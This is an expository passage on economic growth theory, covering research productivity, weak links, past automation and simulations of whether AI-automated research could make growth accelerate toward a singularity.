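If growth accelerated continuously for as long as output produced more minds, that older acceleration is a better guide to AI than modern steady growth, because output can buy machine workers. Even so, it is limited evidence that AI self-improvement would accelerate. In the earlier farming example, the loop could accelerate with returns to research of just over one third. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips needs returns above 1, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets it run only about twice as many machine researchers. Human population growth could therefore have accelerated for ten thousand years with returns too low for AI self-improvement to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

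If growth instead came in jumps, the question is whether machine labour would bring another. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that if a new growth mode emerged once, a still faster one might be possible. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps could reasonably give a better than even chance of at least one more, depending on the starting assumptions. But two cases are a very small sample, and they don't show when another jump would come or what would cause it. Christiano describes how AI might produce such a jump through the kind of fast-growing sector Hanson had in mind. If an automated sector doubled every year or two, it would be adding about 5 percentage points to overall growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy.

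A third response is to trust neither story. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which people who don't know why growth sped up in the past should give some probability to its speeding up again. Christiano draws a similar conclusion from the historical record, which he sums up as "maybe, maybe not". He thinks even this should shift the views of anyone who assumes the future will resemble the recent past.

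## Why modern growth has stayed near two per cent

American output per person has followed a 2 per cent growth path so closely that Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls the fit "remarkable". But he warns against simply extending that trend into the future. Research effort, education and several other factors rose quickly over the same period, and most of them cannot rise for ever.

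Jones had already pointed out the mismatch between research effort and growth in a 1995 paper. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. In Romer's model, where growth is proportional to research effort, that should have raised growth from 2 per cent a year to about 10, but growth did not rise. Spending has also increased without faster growth. By Jones's 2023 figures, American investment in research, software and entertainment such as films and songs rose from about 1 per cent of output in the 1930s to more than 6 per cent in recent years.

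### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of this mismatch. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a million researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent a year, and four million later achieve the same rate, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Companies often report their research spending but not how many researchers they employ, so Bloom and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the spending by the typical pay of a highly educated worker.

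"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity to measure technology in the American economy. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell somewhat, so research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growth constant.

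Overall research productivity could fall even if productivity in each field held steady, for instance if researchers were spreading out over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies and companies.

| Case | What counts as output | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Total factor productivity | −5.1 per cent |
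| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | −6.8 per cent |
| Corn | Yield per acre | −6.2 to −9.9 per cent |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | +1.3 to −3.4 per cent |
| New drugs | Number of new compounds approved | −3.5 per cent |
| Listed companies | Sales, market value or employment | roughly −10 per cent |

The crop figures are ranges because they depend on whether research on protecting plants from pests and weeds is counted. Cotton is the only crop whose research productivity rose on either count. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of scientific publications and clinical trials. By this measure, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

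These figures also give an estimate of r, the returns to research. American technology grew by about 1.6 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 per cent, so each 1 per cent of progress made the next 1 per cent about 3 per cent harder to achieve. If adding researchers doesn't make the others less productive (a λ of 1), r is about one third. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gives 0.38, by dividing productivity growth of 1.61 per cent a year by growth in research effort of 4.2 per cent. The estimates differ mainly because the 2014 calculation treats productivity growth as constant, whereas Bloom and colleagues include its decline.

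The estimate of a 23-fold rise in effort is probably too high. Many inventors in the 1930s worked in small workshops that no survey of research spending would have covered, and more of today's inventors work in laboratories that report their budgets. But the estimate of r doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If effort had risen only tenfold, r would be about 0.4. For r to reach 1, effort would have to have risen only two- or threefold since the 1930s, which is hard to believe.

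### The chip example

Computer chips are the best-known case because progress was so regular. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research effort had grown by just under 7 per cent a year.

Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5 for chips, some fifteen times the figure for the whole economy. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, but chips also improved far more, by a factor of about 3 million. Each doubling made the next one about 14 per cent harder, compared with about eight times harder for a doubling of technology in the whole economy.

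Research productivity can therefore fall while the loop accelerates. If research effort on chips had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply, because r was 5 and the threshold for acceleration is 1. Thorstad used the eighteenfold fall in productivity to argue against Bostrom's singularity. The fall does refute Bostrom's assumption of constant effort, but correcting that assumption doesn't remove the singularity from his formula, because 18 is tiny compared with 3 million.

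A real chip industry run by machines might not have behaved that way. The calculation attributes all the progress to chip researchers, although they also drew on advances in optics and chemistry and on ever more expensive factories. According to the blog Nintil, which examined the data, the estimates also vary a lot depending on which companies are included. Including Intel drastically lowers estimated research productivity, so part of the decline could come from one company getting worse at research.

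A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case and then be surprised that doubling chip density from 32 million to 64 million times its original level takes more people than the first doubling did. Measured in transistors added per researcher, research productivity in the chip industry rose more than 150,000-fold. In the economy as a whole, however, research productivity fell even in absolute terms. Technology rose only about 3.3-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage terms is still about a twelvefold fall in absolute terms.

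### Temporary sources of growth

If r is one third and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, Jones's equation gives long-run growth of only about 0.3 per cent. Actual growth was much faster because other things were rising too. Jones's 2023 paper divides up American growth since the 1950s as follows.

| Source | Percentage points of growth per year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
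| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Machines and buildings don't appear in the table because their stock grew only in line with output. The figure for education is roughly half a percentage point a year because average schooling in the workforce rose by just under a year per decade during the twentieth century, and each extra year makes a worker about 6 per cent more productive. As an example of wasted talent, Jones notes that 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men in 1960, compared with 60 per cent in 2010.

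In this theory, only the 0.3 points from population growth can last. The share of people in research and the years of schooling both have limits, and a country can benefit only once from removing the barriers that keep talented people out. Years of schooling have already nearly stopped rising among younger Americans. The exact shares are uncertain, but Jones has reached similar results for two decades. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones attributed 80 per cent of recent growth to education and research intensity, and in 2021 he put the contribution of population growth at about 20 per cent.

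The accounting explains why growth was well above 0.3 per cent, but not why it stayed so close to 2 per cent. In Jones's 2002 model, growth can stay constant above its long-run rate for a long time if education and research intensity rise steadily. That still leaves the question of why they rose so steadily, and luck may be part of the answer.

### When the number of researchers stops growing

Population growth is ending in much of the world. Women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. If the number of researchers eventually falls, growth in Jones's theory stops, because fewer and fewer people are working on problems that keep getting harder.

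Under this equation, little progress might remain if research effort shrinks. Suppose that technology is improving by 1 per cent a year, λ is 1 and φ is −2, so r is one third. If research effort then falls by 1 per cent a year, technology will never become more than about 59 per cent better than it is now. With a constant number of researchers, it would improve without limit, though more and more slowly.

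Some of this slowdown may have begun. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 per cent afterwards. Growth in the number of researchers also slowed, from 3.2 per cent a year before 2002 to 2.1 per cent in the following twelve years in the United States, and from 3.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent in Japan. The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a change in research effort should take many years to affect productivity.

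Jones describes some offsetting forces, which draw on large but finite reserves of talent. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and both are contributing more research. Women were 4 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and only 12 per cent in 2020, so a lot of talent remains unused.

On this theory, the forces that kept growth at 2 per cent are running out, and growth will stay at that rate only if something new replaces them. A forecast of steady 2 per cent growth is therefore more optimistic than it sounds. Machine researchers could replace those forces without raising growth above 2 per cent, so AI could make a difference even if the growth rate did not change.

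### The claim that productivity grows linearly

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year across countries and periods, and that a linear model forecasts it better than an exponential one. He denies that productivity growth was ever exponential. His findings are the best data for Chollet's view that progress is linear.

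Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 in the first year. After fifty years it reaches 269 if growth is exponential but only 200 if growth is linear, and in the linear case the growth rate has fallen to 1 per cent. After ten years the two paths are at 122 and 120, so a long record is needed to tell them apart.

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested the linear model more strictly in a follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They began by treating the model as unlikely, then used a statistical method to update that belief as data came in. The American data still favoured the linear model, as did productivity records from other countries and the predictions of professional forecasters.

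When productivity grows linearly, living standards grow faster than linearly, because people also accumulate more machines as productivity rises. Under the usual assumption that capital receives a third of income, a fourfold rise in productivity eventually leads to an eightfold rise in output per person. As Philippon notes, yearly gains in living standards therefore keep getting larger in dollars, although the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. More education and employment have also raised output per person, so its steady 2 per cent growth since 1870 doesn't refute his claim that productivity grows linearly.

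Philippon's model doesn't predict when the yearly increase will become larger, as it did in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A line that may bend upwards every century or so can follow an exponential curve fairly closely, or even one whose growth rate rises. His result is therefore a reason to expect linear progress between bends, but AI might cause another bend.

The result, like Chollet's claim about science, also depends on the unit of measurement. Economists can treat technology as multiplying the output of labour and capital together, as Philippon does, or as multiplying the effectiveness of labour alone. Both descriptions are common and often equivalent, but technology that rises in a straight line under the first measure rises at an increasing rate under the second.

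If Philippon is right, the outlook for self-improvement is worse than Chollet himself believes. Productivity has risen linearly since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, so a constant number of researchers would have made less progress each year. With φ at −2 in Jones's equation, doubling productivity cuts what each researcher adds to a quarter. If the doubling also doubled the number of researchers, as in a closed loop, the yearly gain would still halve. But this applies to the whole economy, and a single technology can behave very differently, as chips have.

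### Judging discoveries and counting citations

Economic growth is a poor measure of scientific progress, so some people have tried to measure the importance of discoveries directly. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. Ninety-three physicists from leading departments made 1,370 of these comparisons and favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s over later ones. Chemists and medical researchers rated recent decades slightly above earlier ones, but the difference was small compared with the growth in funding and the number of scientists.

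The survey compares only the best discoveries, and the Nobel committees give about the same number of prizes each year regardless of how much science is done. If the number of good but lesser discoveries had grown tenfold, the survey's results could be much the same. Older discoveries also have an advantage, because physicists learned about them as students and have seen what they led to. Computer science has no Nobel Prize. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the greatest discoveries have not become greater, but it can't measure total progress.

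In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents were. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the older work it was based on, which suggests that it had made that work unnecessary. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores highly by this measure. The average score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously.

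Critics soon found a problem with the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, the index can't count later papers as citing those references, so the paper gets the highest possible score. Holst and colleagues reported in 2024 that such papers are much more common in the older records and that removing them eliminates most of the decline. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains when they exclude these papers. Macher, Rutzer and Weder found a related bias in patents, since the database omits citations to patents from before 1976. Most of the decline disappeared when they corrected it. Reference lists have also become longer, which lowers the score even if science hasn't changed. Until researchers settle these disputes, the index should count for much less than the evidence on research productivity.

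### Rival explanations, and whether they apply to machines

Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, finds a considerable consensus that, measured in a certain way, constant research effort does not bring constant progress. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that is losing speed. The speedometer can't show whether the road is rougher or the engine needs repairs.

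If ideas get harder to find, machine researchers will have the same trouble, as Thorstad argues. But how much this would slow them depends on the field. The r for the whole economy is a poor guide to AI software because it averages over industries as different as hairdressing and semiconductors.

The burden of knowledge would largely not affect machines. If it causes most of the fall in research productivity, an estimate of r based on human researchers is too low for machines.

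Badly organised research is another possible cause. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) describes a popular explanation, which is that there is no real competition between ideas. In a 2021 study of 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans found that in larger fields, citations go increasingly to already famous papers, which makes new ideas harder to notice. Machines could read every paper in a field, which might solve this problem, unless systems with the same training all overlooked the same ideas.

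A recent working paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenges the premise that ideas have become scarcer. It follows the patents of all American companies over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research input have risen. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in law and business strategy can lead companies to patent smaller advances. But companies that patented more also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady, so patents still seem to represent real advances. If the result holds up, the problem lies somewhere between having an idea and turning it into growth.

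Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, this would matter much less to an AI company that uses its discoveries itself, but it would still limit how fast AI could raise output in the rest of the economy. Past economic growth would then be a better guide to AI's effect on output than to the pace of AI research.

Progress might also look slower than it is because statistics miss many of its benefits. People pay nothing for online maps or search engines, so these add little to measured output. Jones replies that manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, slowed even more than the rest of the economy. Its productivity growth fell from 1.6 per cent a year before 2003 to 0.4 per cent afterwards. Mismeasurement also can't explain the long-run fall in research productivity. If each researcher were still as productive as in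 the 1930s, American technology would now be improving by tens of per cent a year, and the unmeasured benefits of free apps could not plausibly be that large.

Even a larger measurement error would not slow machine researchers. It would only make the historical record less useful, since real progress might have been speeding up unnoticed.

In his slides on AI, Jones suggests another possible reason for the steady 2 per cent. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may each have stopped growth from slowing as the gains from earlier inventions faded. Weak links, the tasks that remain slow after others speed up, may have kept any of these inventions from raising growth above the trend.

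## What past automation did to growth

Jones develops the idea of weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. One of his examples, recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold. Better engines would not have prevented the explosion. Research has weak links too. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

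### Why one free task adds so little

Suppose that output, Y, requires several tasks, and that Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each. Economists often combine them as

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, producers use about σ per cent more of it relative to them. So when σ is below 1, a task that gets cheaper accounts for a smaller share of total spending.

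At σ = 0.5 the equation reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is how the times for the steps of a job add up. If a carpenter takes an hour to make a stool and spends 72 seconds gluing, even instant glue would save him just 2 per cent of the hour, so he could make at most about 2 per cent more stools.

The general case works the same way. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks to zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total cost, s. Making the task free and unlimited therefore leaves 1−s of the sum, and the outer exponent turns this into

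new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Jones and Tonetti show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise American output by about 2 per cent. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1 per cent. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy and gives new output as a multiple of old output.

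| σ | Software free (2 per cent) | A third of inputs free | Half free | 95 per cent free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.89 | 3.0 | 108 |

The choice of σ hardly matters when the automated share of inputs is small, but it matters more than anything else when the share is large. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, automating half of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.61, the same automation would triple output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61, the value in a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, and reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

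Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for σ because economists who estimate how easily machines replace labour mostly get values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates already include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines, so σ for a fixed set of tasks should be lower. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. The share should fall if σ is below 1, but the fall does not show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6.

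The formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that about a third of American output goes to people doing cognitive work. If machines did that work for free, those people could move to the remaining jobs. If they all did so and worked as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19, with σ at 0.3 and the same stock of machines. The gain is still limited, but the simple formula probably understates it.

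### Automation in different industries

Jones and Tonetti use the same equation to work out how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either a person or a machine performs each task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This leads to

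productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other influence. For American private business since 1950, capital's share averaged 35 per cent and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points. The baseline is −0.1, and the sum is the actual productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

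A baseline near zero is plausible because these figures already exclude the benefits of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably be only slightly better at writing essays than a graduate of 1950.

They also calculate how much growth each sector would have lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950 in private business and farming, or after 1987 in the other sectors. The last two columns are minimum estimates.

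| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Labour tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 3.6 | 87 per cent |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 |
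| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 |

Weak links explain the 87 per cent figure for private business. If machines had improved only at the tasks they already did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that making them even cheaper would hardly have mattered. Typing, bookkeeping and other work that people did by hand would have held the economy back. The loss is smaller in the other sectors partly because most of those calculations start 37 years later.

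The share of past growth caused by automation therefore depends on how automation is defined. It is zero if only switching tasks to machines counts, and at least 87 per cent if the machines' later improvement on those tasks also counts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the share at "around half".

All these figures are preliminary, and one rests on a shaky source. No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people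 in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all growth could have come from other sources. In their January draft, which had put the lead at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume returns to research of one third, the usual estimate for the whole economy.

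In the first future, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth speeds up, but only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth. Jones's May 2026 slides give slightly higher numbers.

In the second simulation, which has the fastest growth, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version of the paper, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, growth rises from 4.7 to 13.0 per cent. Peter McCluskey's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), which discusses a later draft of the paper, dates the 13 per cent to 2040. Growth in this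 simulation starts well above the actual economy's rate, so the result is better read as a test of what very rapid automation could do than as a forecast.

In this model, whether growth can keep accelerating on its own depends on one number, which combines the returns to research, how much each idea improves machines, and how much of the economy those machines run. Above 1, growth accelerates even if the population does not grow. The number is 0.95 in the first future and 2.06 in the second because ideas improve machines more in the second, while the returns to research are the same in both. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year, but it would approach that rate so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would notice.

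A figure that close to 1 can easily cross the threshold when the analysis is revised. The equivalent figure in the January draft was above 1, and a few months of revision moved it below. The projected near-term path barely changed, so the slow start is a firmer result than the long-run outcome.

Long-run growth also depends on whether people remain essential. Jones and Tonetti compare a world in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people with one in which machines eventually do everything. In the first, growth ultimately falls to half a per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the second, the economy reaches a finite-time singularity, where output becomes infinite. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two worlds grow almost identically for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades would not show which one people were living in.

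### Critics of the assumed pace

McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because he thinks robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. He says the simulations would give similar growth rates if he used his own assumptions. In his view, AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to learn skills that transfer between tasks, and a data set that ends between 2017 and 2023 could not show the effect. He cites the rapid rise in the length of tasks AI systems can complete and extends this trend to physical work. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain after 2030, but he argues that σ matters much less once they no longer involve human labour.

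Jones and Tonetti could reply that this disagreement is about robots, not their model. The trend McCluskey cites comes mostly from software tasks, which are easy to check and require no physical work. The May slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But slow change in the past is weak evidence that a new kind of machine would also bring slow change. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

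The economist Dominic Coey raises different objections in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). He was responding to the January draft, in which output in 2040 was only 4 per cent above trend. He objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. He also thinks AI may change the returns to research by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. And he would count AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population.

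Each of these points has an answer. Companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, so the historical pace of automation already includes that effort. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate. The model already includes digital workers, because they are machines that perform tasks, although their number can't grow separately from that of other machines.

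Coey's best point, which is harder to answer, is that the model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so a discovery about AI has the same effect as any other discovery. The model therefore can't represent AI research that improves itself while the rest of the economy stands still. The simulations provide evidence about how AI might spread through an economy, but little about how fast AI itself might improve. Coey concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

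### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was near. He reasoned that fast-improving information technology could take over an economy if consumers shifted their spending to it as it got cheaper, or if firms used it to replace labour. Both routes require an elasticity of substitution above 1, and both should show up in ordinary statistics.

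If consumers were switching to goods that were getting cheaper, industries with falling prices would be taking a growing share of spending, but Nordhaus found that they tended to lose share. If firms were replacing labour with capital fast enough to produce a singularity, productivity and wages would be growing faster and faster, and capital would be taking a rising share of income. Most of these signs were missing. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that he put any singularity roughly a century or more away.

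In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 per cent. The falling income share of computers and the slow productivity growth since 2003 point the other way.

Tests like these can miss a slow acceleration. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's first future, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share stays almost constant. The tests should be better at detecting a fast acceleration, since growth of 6 per cent would be obvious within a few years. The absence of these signs is therefore good evidence that no rapid economic acceleration had begun when the data ended, but much weaker evidence about whether one is coming.

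Software should show the effects of AI earlier than most industries, but weak links could hide them because a release also requires other work, such as design and testing. Suppose coding makes up half the cost of a release, σ is 0.3, and the amount of other work stays the same. Then 2.8 times as much coding yields 30 per cent more releases, and even unlimited coding would yield only 35 per cent more. If real data showed coding growing much faster than releases, there could also be other causes. Programmers might be using AI for minor changes that were not worth making before, or larger projects might not be finished yet. If delay were the main reason, releases would catch up within a few years, whereas weak links would hold them back until AI also took over the other work.

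### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but expect the economy to grow much more slowly than many people in the AI industry predict. They think annual growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

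They begin by asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years. Becoming twice as rich requires average growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This arithmetic is a useful check on careless predictions, but an average doesn't show how much growth accelerates. If growth rose evenly from 2 per cent and people became twice as rich, growth would reach about 7.5 per cent in the fifteenth year.

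They grant that standard theory allows explosive growth. If machines also did the workers' jobs, the diminishing returns that end growth in Solow's model would disappear. If each machine produced enough in a year to buy one new machine, the economy would grow by 15 per cent a year, given the same rates of saving and wear as in the earlier examples.

Moll and Imas argue that this could happen soon only if several further assumptions all held. The first is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. Earlier technologies spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920. AI could spread faster, since most offices already have the computers it needs, though factories, hospitals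 and building sites would take longer.

They also doubt that people would keep spending heavily on what machines make. As those goods got cheaper, more spending might go to scarce materials, or to services that people value because a human provides them. In an interview with Imas, Patel questioned whether such services could ever be a big part of the economy. Growth depends heavily on their share. If automated industries grew by 30 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, overall growth would pass 10 per cent once the automated industries made up about a third of spending. Double-digit growth is therefore possible alongside human services, but only if automated goods keep a large share of spending while their prices fall.

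Another assumption is that someone buys the output. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that workers are also the customers, so an economy that automates their jobs must eventually decline. His argument is less convincing as a permanent limit, because the owners of the machines could spend or invest the income, and governments could tax it and give some to people without work. A sudden loss of wages could still cause a severe slump before either happened.

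Moll and Imas add the condition that AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of what the economy produces. Jones gives a reason to take this seriously, which is that weak links may speed up the harm from AI even though they delay its benefits. The benefits require many tasks to improve together, while damage to one link, such as the financial system, can be enough to cause harm. But a single attack would lower output once, and only repeated or lasting damage would hold down growth for a decade.

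A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five conditions with an 80 per cent chance each would all hold about a third of the time if they were independent, but these conditions are not. AI that could do almost any job would make both rapid automation and faster research more likely. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth comes close to double digits by 2040 while people still do some essential tasks, so automation need not be complete for growth to be that fast.

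Moll has bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year up to 2033. He would win even if growth followed the baseline of 4 to 5 per cent, so the bet tests only the most extreme predictions.

The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively. Faster adoption or higher spending could raise growth for a while, but only automated research would keep growth accelerating, and that depends on how much machine researchers can discover.

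## Growth models in which machines do the research

In most of the models so far, research effort depends on the number of people. If machines can do research, a company can buy or copy more researchers, and economic growth again leads to more research effort, as it did when better farming fed more people. But a copy of an AI system can start work as soon as there is a chip to run it on, while a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

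Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how many copies of an AI system a company could run. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a leading system could use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. The number rises as systems get larger. By a common rule for training language models, a company with 100 times as much computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy of that model takes ten times as much computing power to run, so with 100 times as much available, the company can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimate that there are perhaps hundreds of thousands of human AI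 researchers, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems.

Millions of copies of an AI system might not do much research at first. If the system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think this would soon change, because AI software has been getting about four times as efficient every year. They guess roughly that automating research might cut the time efficiency takes to double from six months to one or two. Progress would then be much faster, but it would keep accelerating only if the returns to research were high enough.

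### Automation with and without acceleration

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out which kinds of automation leave growth steady and which lead to a singularity. Benjamin Jones also studied the burden of knowledge.

In one of their cases, production consists of many tasks that are weak links, and every year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Growth then becomes steady, even though machines eventually do almost everything. Suppose that σ is 0.5, so the times for the tasks add up. Once machines have taken over half of the remaining human tasks, there are twice as many people for each task that is left and half as many tasks to wait for, so the most that the economy can produce with its human workers is four times as high. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human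 tasks every year, this limit rises by about 2 per cent a year.

The result is different if machines do all the work in production. Saving can then sustain growth by itself, as in the earlier example, where each machine produced enough in a year to buy one new machine and the stock of machines grew by 15 per cent a year. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, after 35 years each machine will produce enough in a year to buy two new machines, and the stock will be growing by 35 per cent a year. The growth rate rises without limit but is always finite, so there is no singularity.

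For a singularity, better technology also has to speed up research. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that a singularity is possible even if people still do some of the work, as long as their tasks are not weak links. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, enough machine work can make up for a fixed amount of human work.

### Automating production or research

Machines that do research usually help produce goods too, including more machines. This makes the loop stronger than in the earlier calculation, which gave a threshold of 1 for r, the returns to research. If σ is 1 and machines do a third of the work in production, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the number of machines by 1.5 per cent. If machines also do all the research, research effort rises by 1.5 per cent as well, so growth accelerates when r is above two thirds. The usual estimate of r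 for the whole economy is one third. By that estimate, even complete automation of research would not make economic growth accelerate on its own.

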